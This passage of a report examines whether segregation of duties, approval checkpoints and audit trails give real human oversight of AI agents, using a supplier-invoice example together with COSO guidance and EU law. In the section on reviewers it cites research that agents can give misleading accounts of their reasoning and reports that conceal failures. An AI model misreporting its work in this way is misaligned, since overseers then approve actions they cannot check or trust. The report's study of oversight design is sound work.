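# Can enterprise workflow controls give real human oversight of AI agents?

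## How workflow controls work and what AI agents are

A workflow control is a rule that a company builds into a business process to limit, check or record what a participant does. Three such controls are old and very common. *Segregation of duties* divides a sensitive task so that no single party can start, approve and carry it out. An *approval checkpoint* stops work until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. An *audit trail* records, in time order, who did what, on whose authority and with what result. Companies developed these controls for people, but many now also apply them to AI agents, which are language models that can carry out long sequences of steps, including looking things up, changing records and moving money.

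A control makes sense only as part of the process it belongs to. *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025 edition), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) rulebook for federal agencies, describes business processes as series of transactions or activities that turn inputs into outputs in pursuit of an organisation's objectives. Hiring an employee and refunding a customer are both business processes. The rulebook is written for government, but its definitions carry over to companies because it has the same five components as the framework they widely use. Business process management (BPM) is the discipline of designing, running and improving such processes. It focuses more on how the activities fit together than on how any one employee does a job.

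Much of this now happens in software. A workflow system holds a model of the process, often a flow chart, tracks each case's progress, and passes the case to the person or program that must act next. In larger firms, the records sit in an enterprise resource planning system, a shared database for orders, stock, accounts and payments. That system can also block actions. For example, an employee whose login lacks the right to release payments can't release one, whatever the reason.

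### One supplier invoice

Suppose a company orders 100 chairs at $150 each. A buyer raises a purchase order for $15,000. When the chairs arrive, the warehouse counts them and records a goods receipt. The supplier sends an invoice. A clerk in accounts payable (the department that handles suppliers' bills) enters it into the system and compares it with the order and the receipt, a check called a three-way match. If the warehouse counted only 90 chairs, an invoice for 100 fails the match and someone has to call the supplier. A manager with authority over the budget approves the matched invoice, and someone in treasury releases the payment. At the end of the month, an accountant who took no part in the purchase reconciles the books, which means comparing the company's own record of payments with the bank statement and looking into every difference.

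Real purchasing is messier than the chair example. In *BPI Challenge 2019*, a dataset on purchase orders at some of the 60 subsidiaries of a multinational paint and coatings company, order lines follow roughly four types of flow, only one of which is a three-way match after delivery. A single order can also have many lines, each on its own path.

The example needs so many people because of segregation of duties. GAO wants different people to authorise transactions, to process and record them, to review them and to handle the assets. A clerk who could also approve and pay could invent a supplier and send it money. With the duties split, the clerk would need an accomplice. GAO concedes that segregation cannot absolutely prevent fraud, because two or more employees may collude. When an office is too small to split the work, GAO asks managers to design some other control.

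The manager's approval is the approval checkpoint. GAO calls authorisation by people acting within their authority the principal means of making sure that only valid transactions go ahead. That authority may take the form of a right attached to the manager's login or a signature, and riskier transactions may need approval at several levels. GAO also accepts automated approvals, in which software authorises low-risk transactions by rule and leaves flagged ones to a person. An approval by rule is not an approval checkpoint in the sense used here, because no person makes the decision. Businesses were therefore already letting some payments through without a human decision before anyone used a language model for this.

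The audit trail records each of these steps. For the chairs, it would hold the time the clerk entered the invoice, the receipt the clerk matched it to, the login used to approve it and the payment reference.

Some of these controls are *preventive controls*, which stop an error before it takes effect, and others are *detective controls*, which find it afterwards.

| In the chair example | What it stops or finds | Kind |
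|---|---|---|
| The system accepts each of a supplier's invoice numbers only once | A second payment for the same chairs | Preventive |
| The three-way match, before approval | A bill for chairs that never came | Preventive |
| The manager's approval, before payment | A purchase that the budget does not allow | Preventive |
| Different people to enter, approve and pay | A payment that one person could push through alone | Preventive |
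| The accountant's comparison with the bank statement | A payment that the books do not explain | Detective |
| The audit trail | Who did what, once a payment looks wrong | Detective |

Whether a control is preventive or detective depends on when it happens, not on the activity itself. If the clerk matches the invoice a week after treasury has paid it, the match is a detective control, and the company has to ask the supplier to return any money paid in error. Because a detective control depends on later correction, GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, as generally the cheaper use of resources. GAO also notes that controls can deter fraud by raising the chance of getting caught, but this only works on someone who minds getting caught.

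### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

In this report, an *AI agent* is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as databases, payment systems or a command line. People also use the word "agent" more loosely, sometimes for any product with a language model in it. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, which is a request in a set format to read or change something. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text.

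The software between the model and its tools is the *harness*. It passes on the tool calls, pauses for approval and resumes the work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build these systems, argues that a practical agent is better understood as a model inside a harness than as a model with some accessories. At its simplest, the harness runs a loop in which the model receives the current state, decides on an action, acts through a tool, observes the result and revises its plan. Without limits, the loop can continue indefinitely or run up costs, so commercial harnesses cap the number of steps, the spending and the time.

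*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing an agent's errors back to their causes, describes such a run. The agent has to check a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. It first queries the supplier table, which lists the firm as approved and low risk but requires procurement review. The agent concludes that it is good to proceed. It then queries the purchase orders and finds one for the right amount, with its status "approved" but procurement's approval still "pending". The agent concludes that the three-way match is satisfied. It ignores the review flag because its written procedure doesn't require it to check that field for invoices under $50,000. Company policy has required procurement review above $25,000 since October 2024, but nobody updated the procedure.

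Nothing is wrong with either tool call. Both are permitted, both return accurate data, and a log of the two queries would look perfectly healthy. The mistake lies in what the agent made of the answers. (A human clerk with the same stale manual might have made it too, or might have wondered about the word "pending".)

A firm can also rebuild the office controls in the harness. Zhou and colleagues describe some harnesses that ask for confirmation before each consequential action, others that let the agent act but show a person the result before committing it, and others that let the agent run until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. Harnesses can log every tool call and hold permissions at several levels, so that a project cannot override the organisation's spending ceiling. On this account, the harness, not the model, determines how much freedom the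 agent gets. Harnesses can therefore support approvals, records and divided permissions, but this does not establish what a person does when the harness pauses for them.

### The same invoice with an agent in it

*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automation from autonomy. Automation carries out predefined tasks exactly as specified, while autonomy lets an agent perceive, reason and choose how to act within limits. Products that firms can buy or build fall at various points between the two, and those at one end would handle the chair invoice quite differently from those at the other.

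Near the automation end, the agent takes over one step and the rest of the process stays the same. One example is the Payables Agent in Microsoft's accounting software, Business Central. It monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, finds the supplier in the company's list, suggests an account for each line and drafts a purchase invoice for a person to approve. According to Microsoft, the agent acts as a user of the system with access only to the parts it needs, and the firm decides which employees may delegate work to it and which steps it performs. Microsoft calls the agent autonomous, and it does exercise some judgement, such as which account to suggest for office chairs, but the order of the work is fixed. In the chair example, it would replace the clerk's typing. If it misread 100 chairs as 1,000, the draft would still have to get past the match, the manager and treasury.

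At the other end, the firm gives the agent a goal, such as handling this week's invoices by paying what is due and querying what looks wrong. The agent has tools for the mailbox, the order database, the ledger and the bank. If 90 chairs arrive with a bill for 100, it might email the warehouse, ask the supplier for a credit note, or pay for 90 and leave a note in the ledger. It might also conclude that the supplier's bank details need updating. Because nobody sets out these steps in advance, the firm can't put a checkpoint at a particular step and has to attach the control to the tool call instead. The harness can hold every call to the payment tool until the manager approves it, whatever steps led there. But the firm has to identify all the other calls that need the same treatment, and it might easily forget the change of bank details.

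*AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a test close to this second arrangement. The agent must match six supplier invoices line by line against orders and goods receipts, list every discrepancy, post only the invoices that match in full, and submit a report. To pass, it must finish with exactly the right invoices in the ledger and exactly the right discrepancies in its last report. In one variant, the warehouse's receipt changes during the task to account for rejected units, so an invoice that used to match no longer does. In another, the system returns only the word "submitted" when the agent first posts an invoice, and the agent has to check the ledger to see what happened. Both problems occur in ordinary office work. They also show why a fixed list of steps can be a poor guide, since matches that were correct when the agent made them may be wrong before the task ends.

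Firms can also split the work among many pieces of software. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a system whose accounts payable group has separate functions for capturing invoices, validating them, detecting duplicates, proposing payments, executing payments and reconciling suppliers' statements. This resembles the division of labour in the chair example, but that division protected the company because different people handled different steps.

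### Why firms reach for the controls they already have

Workflow controls are already in use. Calvanese and colleagues give the example of a purchasing process in which orders and payments must go through a central IT system that enforces "four-eyes" approval, meaning a second person must confirm what the first has entered. An agent that works through that system is subject to the same rule as a new employee, so the firm doesn't need to create a new control.

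Audit is the other reason. US law requires public companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting, and that duty covers an agent that posts invoices to the ledger, whether or not there are special rules for AI. Lamb (2026), in *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*, quotes the accounting professor David Wood as saying that established principles let organisations build systems that are "both adaptable and audit ready".

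Wood co-wrote the most detailed attempt at this, COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published in February 2026. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint body of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Its 2013 framework divides internal control into five components: control environment (roughly, who is responsible and what the organisation tolerates), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. The new guidance keeps all five components and the 17 principles under them.

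COSO's earlier guidance on automation dealt with bots that follow static rules. A generative model, by contrast, can produce wrong output that sounds confident, and its behaviour can shift when the vendor releases an update, so COSO wants firms to treat its outputs as claims that need validation. COSO sorts the uses of generative AI into eight types and suggests controls for each. One type, automated transaction processing, includes matching supplier invoices to purchase orders. Another covers agents that coordinate multi-step tasks.

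The familiar invoice controls change slightly when an AI agent processes the invoice. COSO describes a reconciliation agent that posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a queue for human review, and changing the threshold requires approval from several parties. Segregation of duties traditionally prevents one clerk from both entering and approving an invoice. COSO also wants different people to configure the AI and review its output. Agents that route work can break the segregation of duties, for instance by sending an invoice for approval to the person who entered it, so COSO asks firms to simulate routing changes before they go live. For uses with significant impact, it also wants the audit trail to include the prompts, the outputs and the model version.

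COSO also draws a distinction that a signature alone would hide. If a manager approves a posting on the strength of the AI's output and nothing else, the company is relying on the AI as evidence that its control works, and it owes auditors documentation to match. If the person responsible redoes the match, for all the items or a sample, the company is not relying on it in that sense. Both cases leave an approval in the log. (What else a reviewer needs for the approval to count as oversight is a larger matter, and so is COSO's suggestion that independent AI models could cross-check one another.)

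In one of COSO's cases, a generative AI process records expected expenses based on past invoices. When a supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing, the process misses the change and leaves a month's expense unrecorded. The month-end analysis, a detective control, finds the gap, but the late discovery delays closing the books and requires an adjustment the following month. This case, like the others in the guidance, is an illustration. COSO provides sensible designs and suggested metrics, but no measurements of how often the controls catch an agent's errors.

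Calvanese and colleagues start from process management instead of accounting. Their manifesto, which grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, has eighteen signatories from universities and from companies such as SAP and IBM. They ask organisations to manage agents as participants in a process, bound by its goals and rules, and they call the set of rules a *frame*. An operational frame lists the steps to take, which for the chairs would be "enter, match, get approval, pay". A normative frame sets out what the agent must or must not do, such as "never pay an invoice that no authorised manager has approved", and leaves the agent free to arrange the rest of its work. The frame should also cover roles, segregation of duties and spending limits. A firm can set an overall spending limit and then divide it among its agents. A tight frame also helps with security, because an agent that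 an attacker has manipulated can do damage only within the narrow part of the process open to it.

The manifesto is a research agenda that lists several open problems: how to balance delegation against human control, when an agent should hand a decision back to a person, who is liable when an agent inside its frame still causes harm, and how to make agents actually use the frame. People respond to pay, recognition and workplace culture. According to the manifesto, AI agents will need something that serves the same function, but nobody has yet settled what that should be.

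The clerk in accounts payable had a job to lose and would have needed to persuade a colleague to take part in any fraud. The company's controls depended on both facts, though its flow chart included neither. An AI agent can work through the same system, wait at the same checkpoint and leave the same entries in the log. Do the controls still work when the worker is an agent?

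## What makes human oversight real

Whether a control still works depends on its purpose. The manager's approval of the chair invoice might be meant to stop a bad payment, to give auditors the name of an approver, or to satisfy a written procedure. It can achieve one of these and fail at the others, and for oversight the purpose that matters is stopping the bad payment.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with authority to influence what the system does or what results from it. The overseer may step in while the system runs, reverse a faulty decision afterwards or change the settings. The researchers argue that the main reason to want oversight is to reduce risk, and that doing so reliably requires four things of the overseer. The person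 must have some way of averting the harm (*causal power*), know when to use it (*epistemic access*), be able to act on that knowledge (*self-control*) and want to do so (*fitting intentions*). By their definition, a person who lacks any of these is not an effective overseer.

### The four conditions and the chair invoice

Suppose the warehouse counted 90 chairs but the supplier billed for 100. An AI agent misses the difference and requests a payment of $15,000, which is $1,500 too much. The harness holds the request until the manager approves or rejects it.

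*Causal power* means that her decision affects the payment. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. Rejecting the invoice still counts as an option even if it means a late payment and an angry phone call from the supplier. How much power she needs depends on the system. If the agent only drafts payments, she can prevent one by doing nothing, but if it pays unless somebody objects, she has to object in time.

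*Epistemic access* means she knows enough about the situation to make the decision. She needs to know what the agent is about to do, what could be wrong with it, which options she has and what would follow from each. For the chairs, the crucial fact is the warehouse's count. She doesn't need to know how a language model works or be sure about everything else. Some useful knowledge has nothing to do with software, such as the fact that this supplier often ships the last few items a week late.

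*Self-control* means the overseer can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Lack of sleep can take this away, but so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. A manager who has already approved 200 correct invoices that day is in a similar position. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops on designing oversight jobs, connects self-control with stimulating work and autonomy. On that view, a company can't secure self-control just by telling overseers to concentrate.

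*Fitting intentions* means that she wants to prevent the loss while giving proper weight to other interests, such as the supplier's interest in prompt payment. A bonus for clearing the queue by Friday would conflict with this, as would having a brother-in-law who owns the chair company. Sterz and colleagues describe a milder conflict in hiring, where one person must both guard against unfairness and invite only the best candidates, but can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, though a satisfying job may make good intentions more likely.

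Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. An effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. If the manager sees the count of 90, is wide awake and could stop the payment, but approves it to please her brother-in-law, she is fully responsible for the loss but is not an effective overseer, because she lacks fitting intentions.

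Some experimental evidence supports treating power and knowledge together. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a system without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The experiment measured how participants saw their own position, which may differ from how well they would have prevented a crash. Still, a manager who thinks her decision changes nothing has little reason to look up the warehouse's count.

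The weak point of the definition is the word "sufficient", which doesn't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different things, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The four conditions are therefore useful for finding out why a control fails, but they don't set a standard for when it is good enough. To set one, a company has to count how many bad payments its reviewers stop and decide how many misses it can tolerate. It might tolerate quite a few on printer paper and almost none on changes to suppliers' bank details.

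### Oversight, accountability and compliance

Compliance, accountability and oversight are different questions about the same $15,000 payment. Compliance is about whether the payment was approved before the money left, which the log can show. Accountability is about who has to explain the payment if it turns out to be wrong. Sterz and colleagues, borrowing a definition from political science, treat it as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. Oversight is about whether the manager could have recognised the error and stopped the payment, and whether she would have done so.

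Compliance, accountability and oversight can each occur without the others. A manager who clicks "approve" without opening the invoice has followed the procedure and is accountable for the result, but she hasn't overseen anything. A warehouse worker who hears about the bill for 100 chairs and persuades treasury to hold the payment has exercised some real oversight, although no procedure mentions it and nobody would have blamed the worker for keeping quiet.

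This matters for AI agents because compliance and accountability are much easier to build into software than understanding is. A harness can block any payment that lacks an approval and record who gave each one, but it can't establish in the same way that the approver knew what she was approving.

### Four reviewers

Take four people, any of whom a company might list as the human overseer of its invoice agent.

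One reviewer gets a notification with an "approve" button and a "reject" button, but the payment has usually gone to the bank by the time she opens the notification, and rejecting only adds a comment to the file. She may understand the invoice perfectly, but she lacks causal power unless the bank will recall a transfer at her request. A recall would give her some power, since reversing a bad decision is also a form of oversight, but it can't help if the money went to a fraudster who emptied the account within the hour.

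Another reviewer sees every request in time and can hold a payment by rejecting it, but each request appears as a line of code that calls the payment function with a supplier number, an amount and an order reference. Nothing on the screen mentions 90 chairs, so she can't tell this request from a correct one. A programmer could read the line more easily but would know no more about the chairs. Showing her the agent's reasoning as well might not help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reasoning that doesn't reflect what drove their actions and reports that conceal failures. An agent that missed the short delivery would presumably explain that the order, receipt and invoice all match, so the reviewer would be better off seeing the warehouse's receipt itself.

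A third reviewer has the receipt, the order and a working "reject" button, but she gets 300 requests a day. In an eight-hour day without a break, that leaves 96 seconds for each. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, while also keeping track of the agent's plan, its current state and its earlier actions. In practice, they say, users develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention as they approve one prompt after another. Sterz and colleagues also point to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. When a system works well, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and after a long run without trouble they can become careless. So this reviewer loses her self-control first, and with it her knowledge of each case. More agents would make this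 worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the failures of such systems.

The last reviewer learns about the overpayment two months later, when someone compares the supplier's statement with the ledger. She can still repair this harm, because an honest supplier will return the $1,500, but she could not repair the leak of a payroll file. She can also withdraw the agent's access to the payment tool or correct its instructions, which makes her a possible overseer of next month's payments. If the agent made the same mistake on 40 invoices a month, though, 80 went through before she knew of any.

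All four could be honest and conscientious, but what they lack depends on the harness, screen, workload and timing, which someone else in the company chose. More training might help the person who reads code all day but would do very little for the one whose rejection arrives after the money has gone.

### When a nominal reviewer makes things worse

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that a weak reviewer is not always better than none. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents on algorithms in areas such as policing, sentencing and child welfare. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input.

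Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches works. A rule against solely automated decisions gives an organisation a reason to add a person who rubber-stamps the output. Discretion helps only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones. In most of the studies Green reviews they can't, so they accept wrong recommendations and override right ones. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. "Meaningful" input is supposed to depend partly on the reviewer understanding the algorithm, but in the studies Green cites, explanations did not improve people's use of predictions and sometimes made people trust incorrect ones more.

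Green argues that if the reviewer doesn't catch the errors but her presence makes everyone feel safer, the organisation may adopt a system it would otherwise have turned down. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, its errors matter and the judge's discretion is unlikely to remove them.

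A company can apply the same test to its invoice agent by asking whether it would let the agent pay suppliers without a reviewer. If it would not, the case for using the agent depends on the reviewer, and the company should have evidence that she catches the errors it is worried about.

Green's evidence may apply only partly to AI agents. It mostly concerns a single prediction about a person, such as the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, where nobody can look up the right answer. The number of chairs in a warehouse is easier to check, but an agent produces a long series of actions, not a single score. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues consider the research as a whole mixed. It therefore seems too strong to conclude that people can't oversee automated systems.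 Green's demand for evidence in advance still holds. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, show that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. A company could ask its audit committee to play a similar role.

A reviewer with limited control over an automated system can also be harmed by taking the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

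At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early press coverage blamed human error. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who put the plane into a stall. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

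In both cases the operators were at the controls, so they had some causal power, but they had very poor epistemic access. Elish accepts that they made serious mistakes, but objects that the blame stopped with them and spared the people who had designed the control room, neglected the maintenance or put off replacing the sensors. Green describes the same pattern after Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

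The manager who approves lines of code could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure she had little control over. Her name is in the log beside the $15,000, but the name of the person who decided what her screen would show may not be recorded anywhere.

I don't think the critics' arguments show that companies should stop putting names on approvals. Elish herself calls it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice.

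A named person gives the supplier someone to call and gives investigators a place to start. People who expect to explain their decisions may also pay closer attention, as Sterz and colleagues suggest. They also note that a reviewer who has to file a report when she overrides the system, but not when she agrees with it, may let doubtful cases through. A company could make the effort equal by asking for a short reason either way.

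Naming the person responsible for approvals also helps that person, provided that she can safely refuse. A manager who will have to answer for the payments can decline to approve any more until her screen shows the warehouse receipt. Sterz and colleagues also allow for shared responsibility, so the executive who set the workload at 300 requests a day can answer for that workload, which the reviewer had no power over.

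### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The oversight measures must match the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, which resembles the four-eyes rule in purchasing.

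As of December 2026, these duties do not apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing delays in the technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

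Most invoice agents will probably fall outside Article 14. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement among the Annex III areas, but not supplier payments. An agent that screens job applicants is more likely to be covered.

The other main source of law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is already in force. It restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA supplied a credit score to a bank, which then decided on the loan. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide whether producing a score can itself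 count as a "decision" when another company takes the final step.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the judges saw a risk that companies would otherwise get around Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's commentary, adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it. The outcome depended heavily on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points to the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

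| Condition | Article 14 of the AI Act | The SCHUFA ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Covered: the overseer can override, reverse or stop | Central: a score that nearly always settles the matter counts as the decision |
| Epistemic access | Covered: the overseer can understand, monitor and interpret | Not tested for the lender's staff |
| Self-control | Partly covered, through awareness of automation bias | Touched indirectly, since heavy reliance on the score counts whatever its cause |
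| Fitting intentions | Hardly covered, though fines give companies a motive to comply | Not addressed |

The test in the SCHUFA ruling depends on what happens in practice, so it is harder to satisfy just by naming a reviewer and giving them an approval button. But a high rate of agreement between reviewer and agent is ambiguous evidence of whether the review is real. If an agent prepares 99 correct invoices out of 100, a careful reviewer will approve 99 and a careless one will approve all 100. Their approval rates are almost identical, so the way to tell them apart is to check what each did with the incorrect invoice.

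Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no limit on how many decisions one person may face in a day. Mitchell and colleagues argue that governance frameworks in general offer little on whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. Even with excellent training, a clear screen and a working stop button, the reviewer with 300 requests would still have only 96 seconds to find the missing chairs.

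## Segregation of duties and the independence of checks

Segregation of duties gives several people a chance to stop a bad payment, so a company doesn't have to rely on one reviewer with 96 seconds per invoice. The extra people help only if they notice different things. If they would all make the same mistake, their checks together catch roughly as many bad payments as one check would.

### What the control requires

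Much of the theory goes back to *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by the computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm. Military computer systems mainly kept secrets from people without clearance. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, meaning that records are correct and nobody can alter them improperly. A clerk does little harm by reading the price of 100 chairs but might do a lot by changing it.

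"A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies" (Clark and Wilson, 1987) describes two mechanisms for protecting data integrity. A *well-formed transaction* lets people change data only through fixed procedures that keep the records consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every payment needs a matching entry in another account, so the books don't balance if a bookkeeper changes only one. *Separation of duty*, the paper's term for segregation of duties, splits an operation into parts and requires a different person for each.

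Businesses need both consistent records and a different person for each step, because consistent records can still be false. An order, a receipt and an invoice for 100 chairs can agree even if no chairs exist. In Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, one person who handles every step can make false records balance, but if the steps are split among different people, the records should match what happened.

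Clark and Wilson applied the same idea to the procedures themselves. Under their rule, no one who creates or certifies a procedure may run it on live data. Otherwise a programmer could write a payment routine that skips the three-way match and then use it to pay a friend.

A company can enforce the division of duties in two ways. *Static* separation bars anyone from holding two conflicting roles, so a person who can enter invoices cannot also have the right to approve them. This is easy to check from a list of who holds which rights. *Dynamic* separation lets a person hold both roles but not use both on the same transaction. Two managers may each enter and approve invoices, provided neither approves an invoice she entered. This suits an office where people cover for one another during holidays, but the system has to record who did what to each invoice.

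Nash and Poland gave an example of a dynamic rule from commercial practice that the US government's computer security criteria could not enforce by themselves. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which followed a sensible policy that included separation of duty but failed both the government criteria and Clark and Wilson's rules. A system can therefore divide duties well even if it breaks the textbook rules. With agents, the bigger worry is that a system can follow those rules without dividing duties well.

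### Why it works among people

Access rights are only part of why the division works. In the chair example, the warehouse worker has seen the chairs, the manager knows what the budget allows, and treasury knows which bank account the supplier normally uses. Each has a fact the others lack, so one may spot a problem in an invoice that looks fine to another.

They also have different incentives. The warehouse worker gains nothing if the supplier gets an extra $1,500, and will have to answer questions if the books show ten chairs that are missing. A clerk who wants to steal has to reveal the plan to one of these people and offer a share of the money, and that colleague may refuse or report the clerk. Clark and Wilson suggested making this harder by choosing at random who performs each step, so that a clerk with an accomplice can't be sure the accomplice will get the invoice.

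All of this relies on people's fear of getting caught. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asked fraud examiners about cases they had investigated in which people defrauded their own employers. In these cases, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. Twelve percent of the owners and executives received no internal punishment, compared with 2% of ordinary employees.

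### What the fraud figures show

The same survey doesn't measure the benefit of dividing duties. ACFE compared losses at organisations with and without each of 18 controls, but segregation of duties is not among them and appears only in a checklist at the end.

Of the controls that have been measured, the closest to segregation of duties are management review and a policy of job rotation or mandatory holidays, under which someone else temporarily does an employee's job. Both bring a second person into contact with the work.

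| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference | Median time to detection, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% lower | 10 and 18 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% lower | 8 and 12 months |

These are only correlations. Organisations with a code of conduct had median losses 50% lower than those without one, almost as large a difference as for management review, but the code itself probably doesn't halve losses. More likely, organisations that have one control tend to have many, and are better run in other ways. Businesses with fewer than 100 employees, for instance, were less likely to have each of the 18 controls.

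The sample is also a problem because it includes only frauds that happened. ACFE built it from 2,402 completed investigations, asking each examiner to describe the largest case they had worked on. Dividing duties is mainly meant to prevent fraud, for example by stopping a clerk from approving her own invoice, and the survey omits any fraud prevented this way.

The figures on collusion fit the theory somewhat better. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 with two people and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE suggests that groups find it easier to get round controls, although larger schemes may also need more people.

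However, 49% of the cases involved at least two perpetrators. The survey asked for each examiner's largest case, which probably inflates that share, but the figure still suggests that accomplices are not very hard to find. Many of them did not work for the victim. When ACFE asked who else took part, 29% of the answers were vendors. Dividing duties inside the office does little to stop a buyer who agrees an inflated price with the supplier, because the order, the receipt and the invoice will all match.

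### The arithmetic of two checkers

Dividing duties also protects against honest mistakes. Suppose two people check every invoice, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. Only 1% of the wrong invoices (10% of 10%) will get past both if their misses are independent, meaning that the second person is no more likely to miss an error the first person missed than any other error.

If each checker misses a share *p* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ* (the Greek letter rho), the share that both miss is:

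**p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)**

The first term is what two independent checkers would miss together. The second is the penalty for being alike. It follows from the definition of correlation for yes-or-no events: at a correlation of 1 the checkers miss exactly the same cases, the two terms add up to *p*, and the second checker contributes nothing. (If the checkers miss different shares *p* and *q*, the formula becomes pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).)

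| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | about 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If two checkers each miss 10% of wrong invoices, they might together let through 10, 55 or 100 out of 1,000, depending on how correlated their errors are.

The last column shows that correlation does more harm, relative to independent checks, as the individual checkers improve. When each checker misses only 1% of errors, an independent second checker would catch 99 of every 100 that got past the first, but with a correlation of 0.5 it catches only about half. A company that buys a better model for both jobs will have fewer bad payments, but it shouldn't expect the second check to multiply that improvement.

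A single correlation can also hide errors that checkers share. Two clerks may make typing slips almost independently, yet both misapply a rule they learned from the same outdated manual. If most errors are typing slips, the overall correlation will be low, even though the rare shared error may do the most harm.

### Three approvals for $894 million

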